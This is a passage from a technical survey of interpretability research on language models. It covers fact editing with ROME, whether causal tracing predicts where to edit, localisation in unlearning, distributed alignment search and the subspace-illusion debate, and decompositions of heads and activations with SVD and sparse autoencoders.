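where $C$ summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. Any other key $k$ receives the same change, scaled by

$$\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

If $C$ were the identity matrix and all keys had length 1, a subject whose key had an inner product of 0.6 with $k_*$ would receive 60 per cent of the change. The matrix $C^{-1}$ reduces this spillover for the keys in the sample as a whole.

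Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of false statements to insert. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one in 100 per cent of cases, and in 96.4 per cent when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects, whose answers should not change, the right answer was more probable than the new one in 75.4 per cent of cases, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reduced this figure to 40.4 per cent.

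Edits worked best at the last token of the subject, and those made around layer 18 carried over best to new wordings. This was close to where the effects in tracing had been largest. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts.

### Tracing does not predict the best layer to edit

Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) made the comparison one fact at a time. If editing works by replacing what a layer stores, a fact that tracing locates in layer 17 should be easier to change in that layer than in layer 5.

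They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J already completed correctly, traced each one through the MLP blocks, and applied ROME separately at nine layers from the first to the last. They mainly measured how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability each edit achieved. For example, an edit that raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.95 scores 0.93/0.98, or about 95 per cent.

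Tracing placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that editing methods usually target, but edits within the usual range still changed them. The correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

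These percentages need some care because ROME scored above 96 per cent on average at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation among the other layers for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried four editing methods on five versions of the problem, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer alone explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average. That left more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Further tests with GPT-2 XL, a second dataset and other measures of success gave similar results.

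Tracing helped most when the researchers made editing resemble it, by training the model to give the right answer despite noise added to the subject, but it still added only about 3 points.

Hase and colleagues themselves defend tracing on the grounds that it is used to answer a different question from editing. Tracing finds the activations that carry a fact while the model runs, whereas editing finds weights that can change the answer, which need not be the weights that produced it. Suppose that the middle layers give "Seattle" a lead of 3 logits over "Paris". An edit to layer 6 that adds 8 logits to "Paris" puts it ahead by 5, although the middle layers still give "Seattle" the same lead. Hase and colleagues suggest that edits override stored facts in roughly this way, but they did not test the idea.

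Tracing was still useful for choosing the kind of site to edit. It drew attention to MLP blocks and to the last token of the subject, and ROME does work better on average at that token than at others. But tracing did not predict which layer to edit for a particular fact.

The defence also weakens the reverse argument, that a successful edit shows where a behaviour comes from. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examines edits that make a model more truthful by changing the activations of attention heads. The study tested 24 single heads chosen at random, and at five of them the best edit worked as well as an edit to the located heads. The same caution applies to COAR's edits to image classifiers, and to blaming a layer for a mistake because editing it produced the right answer.

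Later results are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Across the layers of one model, LLaDA, tracing scores and editing success had a correlation of 0.98. In another, Dream, the correlation was 0.33, because edits kept working in layers where the tracing scores had fallen. Both correlations compare layers, not individual facts, so even the LLaDA result is compatible with Hase and colleagues' result.

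The best layer to edit can also depend on the editing method. In *Behemoth* (2026), which uses models trained on synthetic facts, patching pointed to the first MLP block at the subject. ROME also worked best there, but fine-tuning did the least damage in the last blocks. Tracing can also locate the same piece of knowledge in different layers, depending on the form of the prompt. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced rules in GPT-J and found peaks in layers 2–4 when the prompt gave a formula or a description, but in layers 13–15 when it gave an instance of the rule.

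Researchers still use tracing to choose where to edit. *Moir* (2026) selects the run of adjacent layers with the largest total tracing effect. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) chooses layers 3–10 of Gemma-2-2B on similar grounds, but also compares edits to eight candidate ranges on the same 1,000 facts. That comparison is a more direct test of where to edit because it measures the results of editing.

Most editing methods change MLP weights, which is practical because an attention head averages values from several positions and so dilutes a change to any one of them. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that new behaviour can be installed in attention if the edit changes the queries and keys as well as the values. Other researchers edit learned pieces of weight matrices instead of whole matrices.

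### Three meanings of "located"

Some of the disagreement comes from using one word for three findings. A fact may be located in a unit because one can read it there, because intervening there changes the model's behaviour, or because updating the weights there changes what the model knows. In an invented but realistic case, the three tests give different locations for the Space Needle's city:

| Kind of localisation | Test | Result |
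|---|---|---|
| Representational | A simple classifier reads the city from the activations | Works best on the state after layer 20 |
| Causal | Restoring clean activations brings back "Seattle" | Works best for the MLP blocks of layers 13–17 |
| Editable | Changing only the weights there makes the model answer "Paris" | Works best for one matrix in layer 6 |

All three results can hold in the same model. The blocks in layers 13–17 write the city into the residual stream, which carries it to layer 20, where a classifier can read it. The edit in layer 6 writes a signal for "Paris" that the later blocks do not outweigh. It would be false localisation to read "Seattle" after layer 20 and conclude that layer 20 recalls the fact.

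Anyone making a claim about location also has to state the unit and how much of the network the analyst may use. If the analyst may use every layer, all three tests succeed trivially. Even causal tracing often restores the outputs of several adjacent MLP blocks together, five by default in Hase and colleagues' experiments, so "layer 15" can mean layers 13–17.

The size of an edit depends on what one counts. A ROME edit to GPT-J changes one matrix of about 67 million weights, in one of the model's 28 layers. The change has rank one, so about 20,000 numbers can specify it. A claim that a fact is editable in "a small part of the model" could refer to the layer, the matrix or the 20,000 numbers.

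### Does the location help with unlearning?

Unlearning is the attempt to remove particular knowledge from a trained model without damaging the rest. If knowledge has a location that matters for editing, restricting changes to that location should help.

*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether localisation helps unlearning in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, using questions about fictitious authors. The unit was the value vector, the fixed vector that one MLP neuron writes when it is active. For each of three localisation methods, the researchers restricted unlearning to the 10 per cent of value vectors that the method ranked highest. A random 10 per cent gave a better balance between forgetting and retaining, though on Llama the margin over the best method was small on one of the two measures.

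The localisation methods might have chosen badly, so Lee and colleagues fixed the location in advance. They first trained a model on the facts it should keep, then taught it the remaining facts by changing only a random 10 per cent of its value vectors. Unlearning in those vectors worked no better than unlearning in another random 10 per cent, with no significant difference for any of four unlearning methods on either model. This is strong evidence that the place where training stored a fact need not be the best place to remove it, at least when training puts the fact there artificially and the test is how much the model forgets and retains.

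The location may matter more for whether the knowledge comes back. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) stored invented personal details in known places in models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Training on each group of profiles could change only that group's own 5 per cent of the weights, scattered at random. In early tests, restricting training to whole heads and neurons stored the details about equally well, but 1 or 2 per cent of the weights was too little. Training can evidently store facts in weights that don't correspond to any architectural part.

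Boglioni and colleagues measured how well unlearning methods targeted the right weights, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best of three existing methods scored 0.515 on email addresses in the smaller model. A method given the right weights scored 0.915. It also removed the addresses most thoroughly, and the model leaked the fewest of them after further training on other people's details. But one of the imprecise methods resisted this attack equally well for phone numbers and driver's licences.

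The informed method also used a different training objective from the others, and the main comparison did not include a control with the same objective applied to a randomly chosen set of weights. Lee and colleagues had that control, but their main experiments measured forgetting and retention, not whether knowledge returned after retraining. An experiment with both the control and a retraining test would be more informative than either study.

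Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, come closer to this. They argue that methods such as causal tracing tend to select components that extract a fact and turn it into an answer, so editing those components leaves the fact available by other routes. They instead looked for the MLP blocks that add the fact to the model's representation of the subject. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, these were the layers where a classifier's ability to read the sport rose rapidly.

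They fine-tuned Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to assign athletes the wrong sport, using the same number of trainable parameters for the located and the random selections. Only edits to the lookup blocks carried over well to multiple-choice questions. They then retrained the models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63 per cent of the forgotten information after causal-tracing edits, compared with about 20 per cent after edits to the lookup blocks. Classifiers could also still identify the original sport almost perfectly from early layers after the causal-tracing edits.

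The advantage did not appear in every task. Most selections did about equally well at changing the sport of every basketball player, for example. But the results for individual athletes show that localisation can help when an analyst identifies which stage of the computation a component performs and judges the edit by more than the original prompt. Hase and colleagues tested rephrased prompts, but not multiple-choice questions or retraining.

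Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, also found that a model's answers can change while the stored knowledge stays in place. They located vectors in the weights that encode particular concepts. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed them while the model was running. Directly ablating the vectors removed the knowledge and made it harder for an attacker to recover.

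How much other knowledge is lost when a fact is removed may depend on how much the fact shares with that knowledge, as well as on where the fact is. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six small language models on Wikipedia, separating biology from other subjects to different degrees. They then removed biology with unlearning methods that used no information about how the models had been trained. For the same amount of forgetting, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the least separated one under two methods, and about three quarters as much under a third. The training procedure had also directed biology into one head and 64 MLP neurons in each layer, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of reduced sharing from the effect of location.

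## Subspaces of the residual stream as the component

When two kinds of knowledge share neurons and weights, the useful component may include only part of a head or layer. A subspace can define such a component because it can include a small share of many neurons and leave out the rest. The simplest subspace is a single direction, given by a unit vector $v$. The amount of this direction in an activation $h$ is $v\cdot h$.

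### Why single coordinates mean little

Directions are natural candidates in the residual stream because rotating the stream and its matrices together changes nothing, which makes single coordinates arbitrary. There is even more freedom inside a head. For any invertible matrix $A$,

$$(W_O A^{-1})(A W_V) = W_O W_V ,$$

so inserting $A$ and its inverse between the value and output weights has no effect on what the head writes. It does change the short vector inside the head. The fifth coordinate of that vector might track plural nouns in one copy of a model and nothing recognisable in another copy that behaves identically. MLP neurons lack this freedom because of their non-linear function.

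*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example of what an analyst can miss by working with coordinates. A network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It rotates the inputs by 20 degrees to get two hidden values, then answers "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. The hidden values are −0.34 and 0.94 on the input (0, 1), and 0.60 and 1.28 on (1, 1).

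Copying the first hidden value from the second run into the first gives a new sum of only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false". It should have changed to "true" if that value represented the first input. If the analyst undoes the rotation before the same swap and reapplies the rotation afterwards, the answer does become "true". The network therefore represents its two inputs separately, but not in single neurons.

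### Searching for a subspace

Activation patching extends easily to directions. Let $h$ be the activation on the original input and $h'$ the activation on another input. Patching along $v$ gives

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v\cdot h' - v\cdot h)\,v .$$

This replaces the projection onto $v$ and leaves everything perpendicular to $v$ unchanged. A larger subspace needs one such term for each direction in an orthogonal basis for it.

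The hard part is finding $v$, since there are infinitely many candidates. Geiger and colleagues introduced a method called distributed alignment search (DAS):

1. The analyst writes down a simple algorithm that might describe the network and picks one of its variables.
2. For each pair of inputs, the analyst works out what the algorithm would output on the first input if that variable had its value from the second.
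3. The network processes both inputs. The method rotates the two activations, copies a fixed number of coordinates from the second into the first, and rotates the result back.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to bring the network's output closer to the algorithm's. The network's own weights stay fixed.

The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. The analyst chooses the number of coordinates by hand, but Boundless DAS, a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns it through a mask.

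Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a network that compares two pairs of objects and answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm for this task has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second does. The subspaces DAS found for these variables scored 100 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the best groups of neurons from an exhaustive search and 50 per cent for guessing.

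An analyst can mislabel a subspace even when it gets a perfect score. In a version of the language model BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, DAS found a subspace that seemed to represent whether one word implies another, as "taxi" implies "car". This subspace also scored 100 per cent. But a second search inside it recovered the identities of the individual words, with a score of up to 98 per cent, so the subspace held the two words rather than the relation between them. If the model wrongly judged that a taxi is not a car, an analyst who trusted the first label might blame this subspace for an error in a comparison that the model makes later.

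The search can also succeed in a network that has not learned the task. Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to untrained networks that performed at chance. It failed in small networks, but its score rose when the hidden layer was far wider than the 16-dimensional input. A wide layer contains so many random directions that some will steer the output in the desired way.

### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, identified a more specific way for the search to go wrong. Suppose a component's activation has two coordinates. The first tracks a concept, with value 1 or −1, but no later component uses it. The second is always 0 on real inputs, although changing it would affect later components. The component therefore plays no part in the model's use of the concept.

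Now patch the activation $(1, 0)$ with values from $(-1, 0)$ along $v = (1,1)/\sqrt2$. The amount of $v$ is $1/\sqrt2$ in the first activation and $-1/\sqrt2$ in the second, so

$$h_{\text{patched}} = (1,0) + \left(-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\right)\tfrac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2} = (1,0) - (1,1) = (0,-1).$$

The second coordinate has changed from 0 to −1, which changes the output. Patching both coordinates gives $(-1, 0)$, which does not change the output. The direction $v$ correlates with the concept through one coordinate and affects the output through the other. An analyst who patched only along $v$ would conclude that the component carries the concept to the output, which is a false localisation.

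This can easily happen in MLP blocks. In GPT-2 Small, each block maps 3,072 neurons to 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on what the block writes. For almost any concept present in the stream, some combination of these dimensions is likely to vary with it. The block can also write in directions that later components read, even if it never does so on the task being studied.

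Makelov and colleagues found the effect in indirect object identification, the task about John and Mary. In GPT-2 Small, a group of heads in layers 7 and 8 signals whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name movers in later layers use this signal to attend to the other name. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between the two groups, but earlier work had found it contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the position signal in that block's neurons and in the residual stream after layer 8, then patched between prompts that had the names in opposite orders.

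| What they patched | Share of the right name's lead removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| All the MLP block's neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| The DAS direction in those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that has no effect downstream | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
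| The same direction, without the part the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A value above 100 per cent means that the wrong name leads on average. Patching one direction in the MLP block removed nearly half of the right name's lead, while patching the whole block slightly increased it. Most of the effect depended on neuron activity that cannot reach the output by itself. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the block's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect. This is good evidence that the MLP direction reflects the block's position between the two groups of heads more than what the block had learned.

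The residual stream direction passed the same checks. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction the name movers' attention is most sensitive to, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The stream is less prone to the illusion because everything earlier components send forward at that token position passes through it, whereas the real signal can bypass a patch in the MLP block.

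The illusion may also explain why ROME, which edits facts by changing a single MLP matrix, works in layers where causal tracing does not locate the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that a ROME edit in GPT-2 XL is approximately equivalent to intervening on one direction in the MLP block's neurons. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect downstream, the intervention barely raised the probability of the new answer. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway through a layer that did not store the fact.

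### The dispute over the illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), including several of the researchers behind DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They describe the effect as a fact about how networks represent information, and argue that the test for it also rejects good explanations.

Their example is a toy network that Makelov and colleagues used. Its three hidden units hold $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it copies its input. The third unit carries the signal, but its direction, $(0,0,1)$, splits into a part with no effect on the output, $(0,-0.4,0.8)$, and a remainder, $(0,0.4,0.2)$. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the full direction changes the output from 1 to 5. Patching along the remainder changes it only to 1.8, 20 per cent of the full effect,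 so the correct direction looks like an illusion by this test.

The figure of 20 per cent assumes that the remainder, which is shorter than 1, is patched in without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues' code first rescales it to length 1. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the loss larger, but the formula then gives an output of 5, which is no loss. The direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which Makelov and colleagues call illusory, also keeps its full effect after the same treatment, so the test still cannot distinguish the two directions in this network. This is because the network's output depends on only one direction. GPT-2's MLP block writes to 768 dimensions, and there the test did give different results for the two DAS directions.

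Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in their toy network are artificial, since rotating the hidden layer swaps the illusory and faithful directions. They argue that GPT-2 is different because the same rotation would have to mix an MLP block's neurons with the residual stream that bypasses the block. Calling a direction in GPT-2 illusory therefore means assuming that the MLP block is a component in its own right.

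Wu and colleagues also object to measuring success by how much of the right answer's lead a patch removes. A patch that lowers a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would remove about half of that lead without changing behaviour. Patching the MLP direction changed only 4.2 per cent of answers, which they read as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that circuits often spread a signal over several components, so a component that removes half the lead is important even if it rarely changes the answer on its own. The lead is the more useful measure for tracing errors, because a unit-level mistake is often too small to change the answer.

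The choice of measure also affects Wu and colleagues' own experiments. When they counted changed answers, a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 scored about 70 per cent, but a direction in any single head of layer 8 scored 0. The two heads that mattered most, L8H6 and L8H10, together scored less than 20 per cent. Wu and colleagues conclude that the position signal is spread over many heads, which may well be true, but a score of 0 for a single head does not show that the head contributes nothing.

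Their criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. With so little data, many directions could have produced the desired answer.

Both sides accept the algebra but disagree about whether a route that is active only under intervention belongs in an explanation of the model. Such a route does not belong in an explanation of why the model made a particular mistake, because it was inactive at the time. It is still real, though, and may be important to an analyst who wants to edit the model or anticipate an attack on it.

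Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, treat the illusion as one case of a wider problem, in which interventions create activations that the model never produces by itself. For example, if the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin, combining the first coordinate of $(1,0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0,1)$ gives $(1,1)$, which lies outside the disc. Grant and colleagues measured such departures in three common methods, including Boundless DAS.

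Grant and colleagues call a patched activation's departure from natural ones harmless if later computation ignores it, and pernicious if it activates hidden pathways or changes behaviour in ways the analyst does not notice. Whether a departure is harmless can depend on the claim being made. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, an extra term in the training objective kept patched activations closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. Grant and colleagues present this as a first step. They also cite an argument that sufficiently powerful non-linear maps can align a network with any algorithm, which is a reason to restrict the search to linear maps.

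### One faulty direction in a sound head

Instead of training a direction to change the output, an analyst can look for directions in the weights. The singular value decomposition writes a head's OV matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W_O W_V = \sum_{k} s_k\, p_k\, q_k^{\top}.$$

Part $k$ measures how much of the direction $q_k$ is present at the attended position, multiplies it by the strength $s_k$, and writes the result along $p_k$. The directions $q_k$ are perpendicular to one another, and so are the $p_k$. A head in GPT-2 Small has 64 parts.

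This division can expose a mistake that analysing the whole head would miss. Suppose a head writes 3 along a direction that adds to the right answer's lead and 1 along a direction that subtracts from it, and each unit changes the lead by 1. The head adds $3 - 1 = 2$ to the lead overall, so it looks sound, but its second part contributes $-1$. Removing only that part would raise the head's contribution to 3.

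But the analyst could turn the axes by 45 degrees. The head's output then has no effect on the lead along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and contributes the full 2 along $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. Neither direction now looks faulty, although the head's output hasn't changed. An analyst who blames a direction therefore needs another reason for choosing it, such as evidence that a later head reads that direction separately.

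Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, provide evidence of this kind. They wanted to find out how the heads that signal the repeated name's position communicate with the name mover L9H9 in GPT-2 Small. A standard measure of communication between two heads, the composition score, is

$$\frac{\lVert W_1 W_2\rVert}{\lVert W_1\rVert\,\lVert W_2\rVert},$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are matrices from the two heads and the double bars measure overall size. For whole heads, the scores were too noisy to pick out the known connections. When Merullo and colleagues scored each part separately, one part of L8H6 stood five standard deviations above the head's average.

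They then deleted single parts by setting $s_k$ to zero and splitting the remaining product back into value and output matrices. For most of the signalling heads, deleting the highest-scoring part reduced the name mover's preference for the right name by 7 to 14 per cent, but deleting one from L7H3 had little effect. They also replaced a head's whole output with a multiple of one direction, $p_k$. Positive and negative multiples made the name mover avoid names in different positions, whichever names the prompt contained, so the direction carries a name's position rather than the name itself.

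To check for the subspace illusion, they patched the directions between prompts, which removed 97.5 per cent of the correct name's lead and changed 35 per cent of answers. They had chosen the directions from the weights rather than by their effect on the output, so they had less chance of finding a dormant pathway by accident.

Merullo and colleagues also used these directions to study a mistake GPT-2 Small makes. A prompt lists several objects to buy, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model must supply the missing one. The model gets worse as the list grows and tends to choose the last object. When the researchers varied the output along three of the signalling directions, different regions of this three-dimensional space made the name mover attend to different objects in the list. With about nine or ten objects, the regions became small and fragmented. On this account,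 the errors occur because the space the heads share is too crowded, even though the heads work as they should.

Setting the activations to the region for the right object raised accuracy from 64 to 86 per cent with three objects. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51 per cent, roughly what the unmodified model achieved with four. But the researchers used the right object's position in the list to choose the region, so the intervention supplied information that the model might have failed to compute. The result shows that the space can carry the right answer, but it is weaker evidence that crowding caused the original mistakes.

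### How many directions a task needs

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, applied the decomposition to all the attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small. They gave each part a weight between 0 and 1 and trained the weights to preserve the model's predictions with as few parts as possible. On indirect object identification, about 9 per cent of the parts were enough to match the full model's prediction 77 per cent of the time, though accuracy fell from 79 to 70 per cent. On a task that requires choosing "he" or "she", about 3 per cent of the parts matched the full model's prediction 86 per cent of the time.

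On a third task, which requires predicting a larger number than one given in the prompt, the reduced model kept about 5 per cent of the parts, but its predictions matched the full model's only 33 per cent of the time. That figure is hard to reconcile with Ahmad and colleagues' description of the loss from pruning as minimal. The other two-thirds of predictions would count as residual error if the account were judged by exact matches.

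In the name mover head L9H6, one singular direction responded 20 to 25 times more strongly to the first token than to later ones. Another separated names from actions, with average values of 3.52 for names and −4.44 for words such as "went" and "gave". A third responded strongly to names, often more at the first mention than at the second. These differences suggest that the head's functions may occupy different directions.

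However, Ahmad and colleagues caution that they have not established what each direction causes. The decomposition also forces the directions to be perpendicular, even if the functions' own directions are not. Suppose two functions of a head read perpendicular directions with equal strength but write along $a$ and $b$, which are 60 degrees apart. The singular directions for writing are then $a+b$ and $a-b$, rescaled to length 1. Each mixes the two functions, so an analyst who traces a mistake to one of these directions may wrongly blame both functions.

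### Overlap between heads

The 64 directions that a head can write to form a subspace of the residual stream, as do the directions from which it computes its queries, keys or values. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, compare these subspaces directly. If the columns of $U$ and $U'$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the overlap is

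$$\mathrm{PK} = \lVert U^{\top}U'\rVert^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{64}\cos^2\theta_i ,$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the angles between them. The value ranges from 0, when the subspaces are perpendicular, to 64, when they are identical. Two random subspaces in GPT-2 Small would have an overlap of about 5.3. If the subspaces share ten directions and are otherwise perpendicular, the overlap is 10.

Unlike the composition score, this measure does not give extra weight to directions with large singular values. Inserting $A$ and $A^{-1}$ inside a head also leaves the measure unchanged, because the head can still write to the same subspace. Yamagiwa and colleagues object that inserting such a pair between the matrices of two heads can change the composition score, even though the product of the matrices stays the same. Their own measure can also change unless $A$ is a rotation, because other choices of $A$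 can alter the angles between subspaces.

The measures were tested on whether their highest-scoring pairs contained heads with known roles in indirect object identification. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the projection kernel averaged 0.395 and the composition score 0.265. A random ranking would score about 0.25, since a quarter of the heads had known roles. The kernel scored higher than the other measures for connections into queries and keys, but three of them beat it for connections into values. The kernel also performed well on two other models, both with fewer than 1 billion parameters.

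A large overlap means that one head could easily influence another, but it doesn't show whether this happens on a particular prompt. An analyst can use the kernel to identify where an error might propagate, and would then have to intervene on the model to check whether it did.

### Dividing the whole space

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, divide the residual stream into subspaces. Their method needs neither an algorithm to look for, as DAS does, nor existing heads to start from, as the weight-based methods do. They reason that many features exclude one another. For example, the previous token can be "the" or "a", but not both. They expect a model to store such alternatives in one subspace and unrelated information in perpendicular ones.

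If the division is right, activations should form tight clusters or lines within each subspace. If it mixes unrelated features, the many combinations will spread the points out. Huang and Hahn therefore search for the rotation $R$ that minimises

$$\frac1N\sum_{s}\sum_{n}\operatorname{dist}\!\left(\hat h_n^{(s)},\,\hat h_{n^*}^{(s)}\right),$$

where $\hat h_n^{(s)}$ is the part of the rotated activation $Rh_n$ in subspace $s$, and $n^*$ is its nearest neighbour there. They start with small subspaces of equal size and merge those that remain strongly dependent on one another. Unlike the autoencoders that find individual features, this method produces a few large subspaces, each meant to act like a variable with many possible values.

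Huang and Hahn tested the division on five pieces of information that known circuits in GPT-2 Small use, such as the previous token and the position of the repeated name. They patched one subspace at a time and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly the effects were distributed. The coefficient is 0 if every subspace has the same effect and close to 1 if a single subspace has nearly all of it. Their division averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the best alternative, which grouped autoencoder features, and 0.21 for a random rotation. But on two of the five tests, the alternative concentrated the raw effects more strongly. They also found no clear interpretation for some of the small subspaces.

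A test on the larger model Qwen2.5-1.5B is more relevant to mistakes. The model reads a false statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, then has to name the field of his prize. It can copy "Literature" from the prompt or recall "Physics". On prompts of this kind, it copied the answer about 60 per cent of the time. Huang and Hahn then replaced the real name with an invented one, so that the model had no fact to recall, and patched a single 256-dimensional subspace from that run into the original run. With this patch, the model copied the answer every time.

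Patching the same subspace from a run that disrupted only copying did not change the rate of recalled answers. A different 64-dimensional subspace affected copying but not recall. If "Literature" counts as the mistake, an analyst can use this division to investigate whether recall was too weak or copying too strong, even though both signals pass through the same layer. Huang and Hahn advise caution because nobody has worked out the full circuits for this task, and other parts of the model may also influence which answer it gives.

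## Components found by learned decompositions

A 256-dimensional subspace can hold many alternatives at once, such as every field in which someone might win a prize. Most learned decompositions use thousands of much smaller units, only a few of which are meant to be active at a time. Researchers have fitted such units to activations, attention layers and weight matrices. The fit is never exact, so a mistake may lie in what the units leave out.

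### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The best-known of these methods is the sparse autoencoder. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a long list of feature strengths $f_i$, and its decoder turns the list back into an approximation of $h$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i .$$

Each feature has a fixed direction $d_i$ of length 1, and there are usually many more features than dimensions. Training minimises the average over many activations of

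$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i .$$

The squared distance penalises a poor approximation, and the sum penalises using many features or strong ones. Raising $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse approximation. Some versions drop the sum and keep only the $K$ strongest features. Analysts usually name a feature after reading the texts that activate it most.

A transcoder has the same design as an autoencoder, but it takes the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output. It can therefore replace the block, whereas an autoencoder only describes an activation. In a cross-layer transcoder, one feature can contribute to the predicted outputs of several later blocks.

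### Mistakes in the remainder

Write $\epsilon$ for the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reproduce, so that $h = \hat h + \epsilon$. If $h$ is the final residual stream vector, the lead of token $a$ over token $b$ becomes

$$(u_a-u_b)\cdot h = (u_a-u_b)\cdot b_0 + \sum_i f_i\,(u_a-u_b)\cdot d_i + (u_a-u_b)\cdot \epsilon ,$$

where $b_0$ is the decoder's constant vector (written $b$ above). Suppose that $a$ is the wrong token and leads by 1. The features might contribute −0.5, the constant nothing and the remainder 1.5. In that case every named feature could favour the right token, and an analyst who blamed the least helpful one would be making a false localisation.

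A good fit doesn't rule this out. If $h$ has length 50 and the remainder contains only 1 per cent of its squared length, the remainder still has length 5. When $u_a-u_b$ has length 1, the remainder can change the lead by up to 5 logits.

Researchers who build circuits from features therefore include the remainder as an error node. In an attribution graph, the nodes are the features active on one prompt, and the edges estimate how much each feature contributes to later ones. Error nodes make the contributions add up, but nobody knows what these nodes represent.

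In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem with Claude Haiku 3.5. They asked the model to choose the year the Second World War ended, and found that certain heads attended to the option carrying "correct answer" features. They could not work out in detail how the model had computed those features, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens. If the model had chosen 1865, a graph like this might have shown that the wrong option carried the features, but not why.

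Transcoders can also introduce errors and then correct them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* replaced all four MLP blocks of a small language model with transcoders, some of which were trained on activations that earlier transcoders had already distorted. With those distorted activations as input, the best set raised the model's loss by only 0.32. When given the original model's activations instead, transcoders trained this way raised it by 1.6 to 2.2. They had learned to compensate for one another's errors, so a feature that seems to correct an error may be correcting one that the original model never made.

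### Features that split or absorb one another

The features also depend on the dictionary size, which is the number of features the analyst allows. A larger dictionary often replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones, which researchers call feature splitting.

Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether autoencoders find a complete list of indivisible features. They moved features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some could replace a similar feature already there. Others improved the smaller autoencoder when added, so it had been missing information. They then trained further autoencoders on the feature directions themselves and found that features from larger autoencoders often broke down into combinations of features from smaller ones, which means those features were not indivisible.

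An analyst who switches to a larger dictionary may therefore attribute a mistake to a named feature instead of the remainder, or to several features instead of one, even though the model has not changed. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing a dictionary size that suits the task, or looking for a different kind of unit.

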